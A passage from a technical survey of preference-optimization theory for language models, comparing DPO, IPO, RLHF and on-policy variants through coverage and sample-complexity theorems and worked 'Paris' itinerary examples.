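Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses and one judgment on each pair, with one response winning both of its comparisons. After 18,000 updates, DPO's policy gave that response essentially all the probability at every penalty strength they tried. A response that never wins gets essentially none, and they expect such responses to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

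The reward model in RLHF has the same loss and therefore no finite best fit either. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF benefits from fitting it imperfectly. Developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its outputs finite, so the KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. In the Paris example, a reward model that stops at +0.11 and −0.11 keeps the optimal ratio at 9 however long PPO runs. Stopping DPO early can have a similar effect, but the result depends on when training stops. The equivalence theorem does not apply when there is no finite best fit, because the version Azar and colleagues prove assumes that a best-fitting reward exists in order to exclude infinite rewards.

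### Solutions that abandon the preferred responses

Because the margin can grow without bound and some responses are absent from the dataset, training can allow much worse policies. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. They assume that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and that the trained policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that a policy approaches the global minimum exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero while every preferred response keeps some positive probability. The preferred responses' probabilities can be tiny, so nearly everything the policy generates may be absent from the dataset. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the same point about a single pair, for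 which the loss is lowest when the rejected response's probability is near zero, whatever the probability of the preferred one.

In the Paris example, suppose the policy gives Notre-Dame 0.1% of the time, the countryside with probability $2\times10^{-25}$, and the repetition otherwise. Its DPO loss is about 0.007, far below the near policy's 0.589. The probability of a 100-token response falls this much if each token's probability drops by only about 43%.

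Fisch and colleagues note that $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution but cannot change the solution itself. They consider their assumptions fairly realistic, since datasets often have one label per pair and models have billions of parameters. The least realistic assumption is that each response has its own parameter. In a real network, an update for one response changes many others, so training may never reach the solutions that the theorem allows.

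Sharing parameters can also make the problem worse. Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which has one score per word and ignores word order. The vocabulary has four words, the preferred response is "visit the cathedral", and the rejected one is "visit the countryside". The shared words cancel in the loss, so training only raises the score of "cathedral" and lowers that of "countryside".

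If all the words start out equally probable, the preferred response has a probability of 1.6%. This probability rises to 2.2% at first, but falls to 0.03% by the time the score of "cathedral" has risen by 4. At that point, the model produces "cathedral cathedral cathedral" 90% of the time. The loss falls throughout. In a language model, the probability of each word depends on the context, so the model need not collapse in this way, and only measurements can show which responses become more probable.

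### What a fixed margin repairs

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to stop the runaway margin. For each pair, let $h_i$ be the log of the policy's ratio between the preferred and rejected responses, minus the log of the reference policy's ratio. The IPO loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2,\qquad h_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}{\pi_\theta(y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}$$

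The constant $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. The factor of one half arises because the derivation counts each pair twice, with a target of $1/\tau$ in the recorded order and 0 in the reverse order, which average to $1/(2\tau)$. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again if the margin exceeds its target.

With IPO, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy even when judges are unanimous. Suppose there are only two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and judges always prefer the same one. IPO's policy gives the preferred response 99% of the time when $\tau=0.1$, 62% when $\tau=1$ and 51% when $\tau=10$. DPO's optimum gives it 100% of the time for all three values of $\tau$.

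The fixed margin does not limit the probability of unseen responses. With $\tau=0.1$ in the Paris example, the target margin is 5, which makes Notre-Dame about 148 times as probable as the countryside. A policy that gives Notre-Dame, the countryside and the repeated "Paris" probabilities of roughly 0.973, 0.007 and 0.02 meets this target and has zero loss. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.099, 0.0007 and 0.90, which mostly repeats "Paris".

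Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the pairs are drawn from a distribution covering every response the reference policy can give. Their appendix describes infinitely many solutions when one response is never sampled. Chen and colleagues' convex version of IPO also assumes that every response has a positive probability of being sampled. Sampling from a language model satisfies that assumption in theory, but any finite dataset omits almost all possible responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes that IPO controls the ratio within a pair but not the policy's distance from the reference. IPO can still be useful in practice. In language-model tests by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, it generally stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did under the same penalty setting.

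Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the missing constraint to a part of the DPO loss that finite data weaken. They call the problem likelihood underdetermination. With unlimited data, they show, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

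Here $s(y)$ is the response's average win rate minus one half, and $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The first term rewards responses that win often. The second can be computed without preference labels. If the average covers every response, the second term is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy. Ordinary DPO estimates both terms from the labelled pairs alone, so the second term no longer restrains the policy on unseen responses.

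If the second term covers all responses and a solution exists, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is the same for every unseen response. Responses that win more than half the time get a higher ratio, and those that win less than half the time get a lower one. The near policy satisfies this condition, with ratios of 1.8 for Notre-Dame, 1 for the repetition and 0.2 for the countryside. The far policy violates it by making the repetition 45 times as probable as the reference does. Averaging over every possible response is infeasible, so Guo, Li and Chen treat all the unseen ones as a single response. This cautious rule removes the ambiguity by giving every unseen response the same ratio, whether it is an excellent itinerary or a page of repeated "Paris".

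## Theorems on data coverage and sample size

A preference dataset compares only a tiny share of the possible responses, so a guarantee about the trained policy must limit how often the policy produces responses outside the dataset. Theorists do this through *coverage*, which measures how well the distribution that generated the data includes the responses another policy would give. With good coverage, a small error on the data implies a small error in the policy. Coverage also affects how many preference pairs a learner needs.

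### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues study pairs sampled from the reference policy. *Global coverage* holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

*Local coverage* requires the same inequality, with a constant $C_\kappa$, only for policies whose average reverse KL from the reference policy is at most $\kappa$ (a "KL ball"). The local constant never exceeds the global one, because fewer policies have to satisfy the inequality.

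In the Paris example, the reference policy produces the page of repeated "Paris" 2% of the time. A policy that always produces it has a ratio of 50, so the global constant is 50. The near policy had a reverse KL of 0.36, and no policy within that distance can produce the repetition more than about 22% of the time, so the local constant is about 11.

If a language model could represent any policy, the global coverage constant would be one divided by the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. There are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the constant would be at least $10^{470}$. A coverage bound is therefore informative only if something limits which policies training can reach.

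### From an average error to a loss of value

Suppose DPO's implicit reward $\hat r$ has a mean squared error of $\delta$ over the reference policy's responses, up to a constant for each prompt. Song and colleagues prove that the DPO policy $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\delta}\big)$$

where $O$ hides a fixed numerical factor. The proof starts from an inequality about the reward error $e=r^*-\hat r$:

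$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_2)\big]$$

This holds because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for its own implicit reward, so $\pi^*$ can outperform it only through errors in that reward. The average on the right is at most the root mean square of the same difference. The data give that root mean square for responses from the reference policy, but the inequality uses responses from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. Switching from the reference policy to either of these multiplies the probability of each response by at most $C_{\text{glo}}$. The difference involves two responses, so the mean square grows by a factor of at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$ and its square root by at most $C_{\text{glo}}$.

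The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a bizarre response once in a million samples, and that response's implicit reward is 15 too high. The root-mean-square error is 0.015 and the global constant is at least a million, so the theorem allows a loss of about 21,000. With $\beta=1$, the actual loss is 10.

The guarantee fails without global coverage. Song and colleagues construct a case with three responses, the third of which has zero probability under the reference policy. They start from the optimal policy and lower the implicit rewards of the first two responses by $\sqrt\delta$ each. The mean squared error is then exactly $\delta$, but the probability lost by the first two responses moves to the third. With $\sqrt\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the third response has a probability of 9.5%. The reverse KL is therefore infinite, and the RLHF objective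 is minus infinity.

Xu and colleagues' counterexample assumed that judges never disagree. This counterexample allows noisy preferences and a bounded true reward, and it requires only a tiny error. IPO has the same problem even when training minimizes the IPO loss exactly.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL penalty is finite. If the third response has a reference probability of $10^{-470}$, the reverse KL in the example is about 103 and the penalty about 10, which would far outweigh rewards between −1 and 1. The construction shows that some accurate-looking policies are this bad, but not that gradient descent finds them.

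### The work done by a bounded reward model

For RLHF, Song and colleagues assume that the reward model's outputs always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy is itself a candidate in the optimization and pays no penalty, so the RLHF policy must score at least as well under the fitted reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(x,y)]$$

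The two average rewards differ by at most $2R'$, so the reverse KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. The RLHF policy therefore stays within a KL ball of radius $\kappa=2R'/\beta$, and the earlier proof applies with the local constant $C_\kappa$. The loss of value is $O(C_\kappa\sqrt\delta)$.

The assumption of a bounded reward model separates RLHF from DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on their three-response example if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They consider that unrealistic, because developers routinely clip or normalize the scores during reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit. If DPO could choose only among policies inside the same KL ball, it would have the same guarantee. HyPO, a hybrid algorithm from the same paper, approximates this restriction by adding to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on newly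 sampled responses.

A KL limit alone gives little protection against large ratios between a policy's probabilities and the reference's. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20. A policy that always gives one response has a reverse KL of $\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is that response's reference probability, so the KL ball contains such a policy for any response with $q$ above about two in a billion. It also contains a policy that gives a response with reference probability $10^{-470}$ almost 2% of the time, a ratio of about $10^{468}$. Song and colleagues note that the ratio inside the ball can be exponentially large, and they assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

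The bounded reward gives a more useful limit. By the formula for the optimal policy, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $\exp(2R'/\beta)$, or about 490 million in this case. This rules out responses with a reference probability of $10^{-470}$, but not the repeated "Paris", which starts at 2%.

### When a small loss hides a large error

These theorems take the reward error $\delta$ as given. Training only measures a loss, and whether a small loss implies a small error depends on the shape of the loss function. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) expresses this through curvature. A policy with nearly minimal loss must have nearly correct rewards if the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, but it need not if the loss is flat, because many different rewards then give almost the same loss.

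DPO's logistic loss flattens as the margin between the two responses' implicit rewards grows. Raising that margin from 7.3 to 8.3 reduces the loss on the pair by only about 0.0004. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a policy's loss exceeds the minimum, $c$ the curvature, and $B$ the largest possible gap between two responses' log-ratios. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

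$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\Delta}{c}}+\frac{e^{B}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\Delta}{c}$$

Their coverage constant $C$ compares the average squared reward error under $\pi^*$ with that under the data. It requires the data to cover only the target policy, whereas Song and colleagues need coverage of every policy that training might return. In exchange, their bound includes the factor $e^B$. Agarwal and colleagues estimated $B$ at the end of training as 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO, which makes $e^B$ about $6\times10^{31}$ for DPO and 108 for IPO. The curvature, measured on the implicit rewards, was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. The bound for DPO is far too large to guarantee anything.

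The experiment behind these estimates trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A Gemini model compared the summaries with those of the starting model. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it peaked about as fast and stayed there. The pattern fits the theorem, though IPO's fixed margin could also explain it. Also, the two losses have the same target policy only in special cases. The squared loss recovers the true reward if the chance of winning rises linearly with the reward difference, an assumption that Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

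### Coverage of features

The ratio of probabilities is a strict measure of coverage because it treats each response as unrelated to the others. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on how much practical detail a response contains. Comparing a response that has no detail with one that has a little then shows how much detail is worth, and so gives the reward of a very detailed itinerary that appears in no comparison.

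Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, and a reward equal to a weighted sum of those numbers. The 10,000 pairs covered only the first 50 responses, and the best response was among the other 50. DPO and a reinforcement learning method both raised the probability of the best response, even as the preferred responses in the data became less probable. In a second simulation, 500 responses had no features in common, and the pairs covered half of the responses. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although their rewards were random.

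Coverage can therefore mean that the data vary in every feature that matters. Kim and colleagues define it with a constant that compares variances. If some combination of features has a hundred times less variance in the data than under the target policy, the constant is at least 100. This constant is never larger than the maximum ratio of probabilities, and it can be much smaller.

### How many labels a fixed dataset needs

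The mean squared error $\delta$ is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so under the bounds of Song and colleagues, halving the loss of value takes four times as many pairs. Kim and colleagues ask whether repeatedly collecting new pairs does better.

The policies have the form $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y))$, where $\phi$ lists the features of a response and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. Training adjusts only the weights, which lie within distance $R$ of the target weights $\theta^*$. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The error is the distance between the learned weights and $\theta^*$.

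Kim and colleagues prove that any learner limited to $n$ pairs from the starting policy has, in the worst case, an error at least of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the coverage constant at distance $R$. Reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. Their hard case is a starting policy that rarely gives some of the responses the target gives often. If only one pair in $C$ is informative about such a response, and estimating its reward to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ informative pairs, the learner needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in total.

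The bound applies to every method that uses those pairs. RLHF with a reward model fitted to them also has only the original labels, so in this worst case it needs just as many pairs.

### Why each round improves the next

Kim and colleagues analyse a form of on-policy DPO in which each round minimizes the DPO loss on a newly labelled batch sampled from the latest policy. The loss uses the original reference policy in every round.

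After the first batch, the policy is closer to the target and gives the relevant responses more often. The second batch therefore contains more informative comparisons, and training on it brings the policy closer still. In the analysis, the squared error after a round is proportional to $C(r)/n$, where $r$ is the error before the round and $C(r)$ is the coverage constant at that distance.

Kim and colleagues prove that $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. For example, if $C(r)$ equals that bound, the starting distance is 3, and the batch size brings the error down to 1 in the first round, then each later error is $e^{r-3}$. In the fixed-data column, all the labels go to pairs from the starting policy.

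| Batches of labels | Error with on-policy rounds | Error with fixed data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

Training on fixed data would take about 360 batches to reach an error of 0.053. The on-policy error stops improving at about the same level, because labels are noisy even when the policy is at the target. Reducing the error further requires larger batches.

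The general result has the same form. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds and a total number of labels on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, while fixed data need $C/\varepsilon^2$. Although the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, on-policy DPO still needs $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. It saves labels because coverage no longer multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $R=4$ and $C=e^8$ (about 3,000), the formulas give 30 million labels for fixed data and 160,000 for on-policy DPO, a ratio of about 190.

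These formulas omit large constants. The on-policy bound contains the factor $52e^{4\beta R}$, which is about 2,800 when $\beta R=1$, along with further factors that grow with the number of features. The figures are therefore not estimates of how many labels are needed in practice.

### The perfect judge

The on-policy learner in this theorem, unlike RLHF with a fixed reward model, gets new labels every round from a judge who follows the true preferences exactly. The theorem can therefore explain why online DPO with a human or AI judge beats offline DPO, but it does not explain an advantage of PPO over DPO when both start from the same preference pairs.

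Kim and colleagues analyse a learner that fits the differences between an existing reward model's scores for newly sampled responses. Since the scores contain no label noise, the error falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. However many responses the policy generates, the error can't fall below that of the reward model.

Developers can also improve coverage by choosing how to sample comparisons. Kim and colleagues construct a sampling distribution that developers could compute before training and that spreads comparisons over all combinations of features. Mixing it with the policy's own samples removes the coverage constant from the bound and takes only two rounds. The construction requires known features and a separate optimization for every prompt, which would be hard to do for a real language model.

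Their experiments use imperfect judges. In the first, a reward model labelled summaries from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes over the first round's data levelled off and then got worse. The on-policy run also received five batches of labels, while the other run received only one, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from better coverage.

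In the second, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, after correcting for length. The rate was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes of off-policy DPO. On-policy DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after three successive rounds. Tang and colleagues tested coverage more directly by training offline on the shuffled data of an online run, and their result is evidence against coverage as the explanation.

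### When only the best response matters

Kang (2026) proves a much more favourable result for fixed data in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Kang considers only which response the fitted reward ranks first and ignores the policy's probabilities. The error, called *temperature-zero regret*, is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response ranked first. The expected error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so a fixed dataset from the reference policy needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to reach an expected error of $\varepsilon$.

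This task is easier because the chance of picking the worse of two options falls exponentially with more data, provided there is a definite gap between them. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the chance that a majority vote picks the wrong side is below 1% after 230 tosses and below 0.01% after 460. Estimating the 60% itself takes 2,400 tosses for a standard error of one percentage point, and 240,000 for a tenth of a point.

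The theorem therefore requires the best response to beat all others by some minimum margin under every reward function the learner considers. The true reward must also be one of these functions, and they must form a compact set, which loosely means that a finite number of them can approximate all the rest.

A neural network reward model whose weights can vary continuously meets the margin condition only if all settings of the weights give the same best response, which leaves nothing to learn. Suppose one setting ranks the itinerary first and another ranks Notre-Dame first. Moving gradually from one to the other must pass through a tie for first place, and a tie violates the condition. The theorem is more informative for families with gaps between their members, such as a finite list of candidate rewards.

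Kang acknowledges that the reward family in the paper's simulation breaks the condition, because it includes a reward that is zero everywhere. The true reward did have a margin, however. The simulation had six responses and a reward with 25 weights. Over datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in error better than a curve proportional to $1/n$. Fast learning in this example evidently doesn't require the full condition.

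The result still depends on coverage through the constant in front of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which depends on how much a wrong reward raises the average loss on pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives the best response once in a million samples, only about two pairs in a million include it, and misjudging it barely changes the average loss. By Kang's formula, the required number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of that change. Even with rewards between −1 and 1 and a fairly noticeable change of 0.01, the constant is about 9 million.

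The theorems do not contradict one another, because they measure different errors under different assumptions:

| Result | Measure of error | Source of the labels | Comparisons needed for error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, DPO | Shortfall in the RLHF objective | Pairs from the reference policy | At most about $C_{\text{glo}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Song and colleagues, RLHF | Shortfall in the RLHF objective | The same pairs, with a bounded reward model | At most about $C_\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
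| Kim and colleagues, fixed data | Distance from the target weights | Pairs from the starting policy | At least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case |
| Kim and colleagues, on-policy | Distance from the target weights | New labels from a perfect judge | At most about the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ |
| Kang | Reward lost by the top-ranked response | Pairs from the reference policy | At most about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, given a margin |

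Kang also cites an earlier result that offline learning needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons to reduce the shortfall in the RLHF objective to $\varepsilon$. This agrees with the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate of Kim and colleagues, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the weights, because near the target the shortfall is proportional to the square of that error. The earlier result also suggests that the upper bounds of Song and colleagues overstate how many comparisons are needed for high accuracy.

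The relevant measure depends on how the model is used. A system that generates many candidates and returns the one with the highest fitted reward only needs the top of the ranking to be correct. A chatbot that samples from its policy also needs accurate probabilities, because users see whatever it samples.

### Responses the policy almost never gives

On-policy sampling improves coverage only after the policy has produced a good response. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* with a two-response example. If the reference policy very rarely gives the better response, online DPO may never sample it, and comparing the other response with itself provides no information. With some fixed probability, every policy online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the objective for up to $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, each with one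 new pair.

The number of rounds depends heavily on $\beta$, rising from about 6 at $\beta=0.05$ to about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The theorem does not apply above roughly $\beta=0.087$. The problem is serious when the penalty is small relative to the rewards, which is when the best policy may differ most from the reference. Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from the common criticism that DPO lacks on-policy data, because PPO fails here for the same reason as DPO.

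The remedy proposed by Xie and colleagues, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The bonus lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, which pushes the policy towards less familiar ones unless the collected preferences count against them. They prove that XPO finds a near-optimal policy with a reasonable number of labels even when the reference policy has poor coverage, under standard conditions on how hard the problem is to explore. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without an exploration bonus while using much less preference data.

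In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) give a further lower bound. As Kim and colleagues describe it, any learner that starts from the reference policy, online or offline, needs roughly as many samples as the target's coverage constant in the worst case. The on-policy theorem of Kim and colleagues has the same requirement, since its first batch must be about as large as the coverage constant. For example, if the reference policy gives a correct proof once in a billion attempts, a judge who would recognize it immediately would still need about a billion samples to see one.

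## Theorems on limited models and on the value of a separate reward model

A reward model fitted to the preference pairs adds no information about the judges. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base this on the data processing inequality from information theory, which implies that no computation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. They also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optima if the reward models and the policies' implicit rewards form the same set of functions. The equivalence holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, but it assumes exact optimization and, when there is a reference policy, that the policy class contains the optimum.

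Yet RLHF often does better in practice. If training a separate reward model has a lasting benefit, it must come from a difference in what reward models and policies can express, or in how easily training finds a good one of each.

### When the policy cannot express the optimum

A model with 8 billion parameters cannot set the probabilities of $10^{470}$ responses independently, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible reward functions. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which of these rewards DPO selects. For one prompt and unlimited labels, it is

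$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_\Pi}\ \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathcal{B}\big(\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\big)\,\Big\|\,\mathcal{B}\big(\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$ is the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between two responses, and $\mathcal{B}(q)$ is again a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. DPO thus projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}_\Pi$. If the true reward lies outside that set, how well DPO fits each pair depends on the counts $n_{y,y'}$.

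Suppose the Paris prompt has three responses: an itinerary with a true reward of 1, a recommendation of Notre-Dame with 0.8, and a page of repeated "Paris" with −3. The reference policy gives each a third of the time. The trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which multiplies a feature worth 0 for the itinerary, 1 for Notre-Dame and −1 for the repetition:

$$\pi_\theta(y)\propto \exp\big(\theta\,\phi(y)\big),\qquad \phi=(0,\,1,\,-1)$$

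A positive $\theta$ favors Notre-Dame and a negative one favors the repetition. No value of $\theta$ makes the itinerary the most probable response.

Suppose 95% of the comparisons are between the itinerary and Notre-Dame, and 5% are between the itinerary and the repetition. Judges prefer the itinerary to Notre-Dame 55% of the time, which pushes $\theta$ down, and they prefer it to the repetition 98.2% of the time, which pushes $\theta$ up. At $\theta=0$, each push equals the pair's share of the comparisons times the amount by which the itinerary's win rate exceeds one half. The downward push is $0.95\times0.050=0.047$ and the upward push is $0.05\times0.482=0.024$, so DPO's first step makes $\theta$ negative and raises the probability of the worst response.

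The gradient of the expected reward points the other way. At the uniform policy it is $\tfrac13(1\times0.8+(-1)\times(-3))=1.27$, so $\theta$ should rise. DPO also raises $\theta$ when the two comparisons are equally common, but it lowers $\theta$ once comparisons with Notre-Dame make up more than about 91% of the data.

Training to the minimum makes the difference larger. These are the results with $\beta=0.1$:

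| | Reference | DPO, shares 95% and 5% | DPO, equal shares | Best for the RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0 | −0.93 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Itinerary | 0.333 | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Notre-Dame | 0.333 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Repetition | 0.333 | 0.645 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Average reward | −0.40 | −1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A reward model with a separate output for each response can fit each comparison without worsening its fit to the other, so it would learn all three rewards, up to a constant, from the same lopsided data. Reinforcement learning could then find the policy in the last column. The reward model adds no information to the data, but it preserves information that a one-parameter policy cannot represent.

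The failure needs both a limited policy and lopsided sampling. If all three possible pairs were equally common, DPO would make $\theta$ positive.

Gopalan and colleagues' own example also has three responses and one parameter. The responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and almost all the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst. With $\beta=1$, DPO cuts the probability of the best response from 33% to about 9% and lowers the average reward from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower the average reward.

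The reference policy in that example gives each response a third of the time, so the global coverage constant is only 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that good coverage is not sufficient for DPO to succeed. Their conclusion is compatible with the bound of Song and colleagues because that bound assumes a small reward error, which a policy class that can't express the reward may never reach.

### A correction that adds slack to the reward

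When $\beta$ is large and the policy can barely move, many different rewards lead RLHF to the same policy. Gopalan and colleagues use this to repair DPO. Their method, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response and trains the offsets together with the policy. The offsets must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

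This condition allows only offsets that would not change RLHF's direction if added to the true reward. These offsets can absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express.

In the Paris example, the condition requires Notre-Dame and the repetition to have the same offset. The true rewards then fit exactly, with an offset of 1 for the itinerary, −1.1 for the other two, and $\beta\theta=1.9$. The shares of the comparisons no longer affect the fit. For $\beta=10$ this gives $\theta=0.19$, close to the RLHF objective's exact optimum of 0.18. For $\beta=0.1$ it gives 19, far above the exact 2.7, because the theory covers only small movements away from the reference policy.

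In the main experiment, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. The model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. Their other comparisons mostly measure whether a model ranks given pairs correctly, which is weaker evidence of what it would write.

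The theory may not explain these gains. A dataset of $n$ pairs has $2n$ offsets, and a large model has far more parameters. The gradients in the condition are then normally linearly independent, so only offsets of zero satisfy it exactly, and with those AuxDPO is the same as DPO. For large models, the implementation imposes the condition as a soft penalty on each batch and keeps the offsets away from zero. Runs that trained only the last layer or a small set of added parameters support the theory better. In those runs the policy is limited, the condition allows nonzero offsets, and AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO.

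### Which method wins under which limitation

A reward model can be limited too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the methods by the value of the RLHF objective under the true reward, assuming unlimited labels and exact optimization:

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express the optimum? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
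| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better; online DPO may not close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may fall short |
| No | No, and both express the same rewards | RLHF equals offline DPO; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one can express more than the other | Either can win |

The proof for the second row uses three responses, two equally good and one bad. Under every policy in the class, the log-probability of the bad response is midway between those of the two good ones, so making one good response more likely than the bad one makes the other good response less likely than it. DPO's loss penalizes this on every comparison that involves the less likely good response, so DPO stays at the uniform policy. RLHF needs only one good response to get a high reward. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, $\beta=1$ and a cap on the policy's parameter, the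 uniform policy scores 8, while the best policy scores about 9.9 by giving one of the good responses 87% of the time.

Unlike the lopsided Paris data, this example involves no unlucky sampling. In a numerical check in the same paper, online DPO got stuck at the same policy, even with a sampler designed to bring its gradient close to that of the RLHF objective. Gopalan and colleagues object that the example depends on a degenerate, symmetric reward. The symmetry also matters for RLHF. The gradient of its objective is zero at the uniform policy, so a run that starts there needs some sampling noise before it moves.

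Moving the same restriction from the policy to the reward model reverses the result. The best-fitting restricted reward is constant, so RLHF leaves the uniform policy unchanged and scores 8. An unrestricted DPO policy reaches the optimum, which scores about 11.6.

In the fourth row, online DPO gains by sampling responses from the current policy, which gives comparisons between those responses more weight in the fit. It learns nothing new about any pair, because the reward model and policy have the same limits and the offline data already have unlimited labels.

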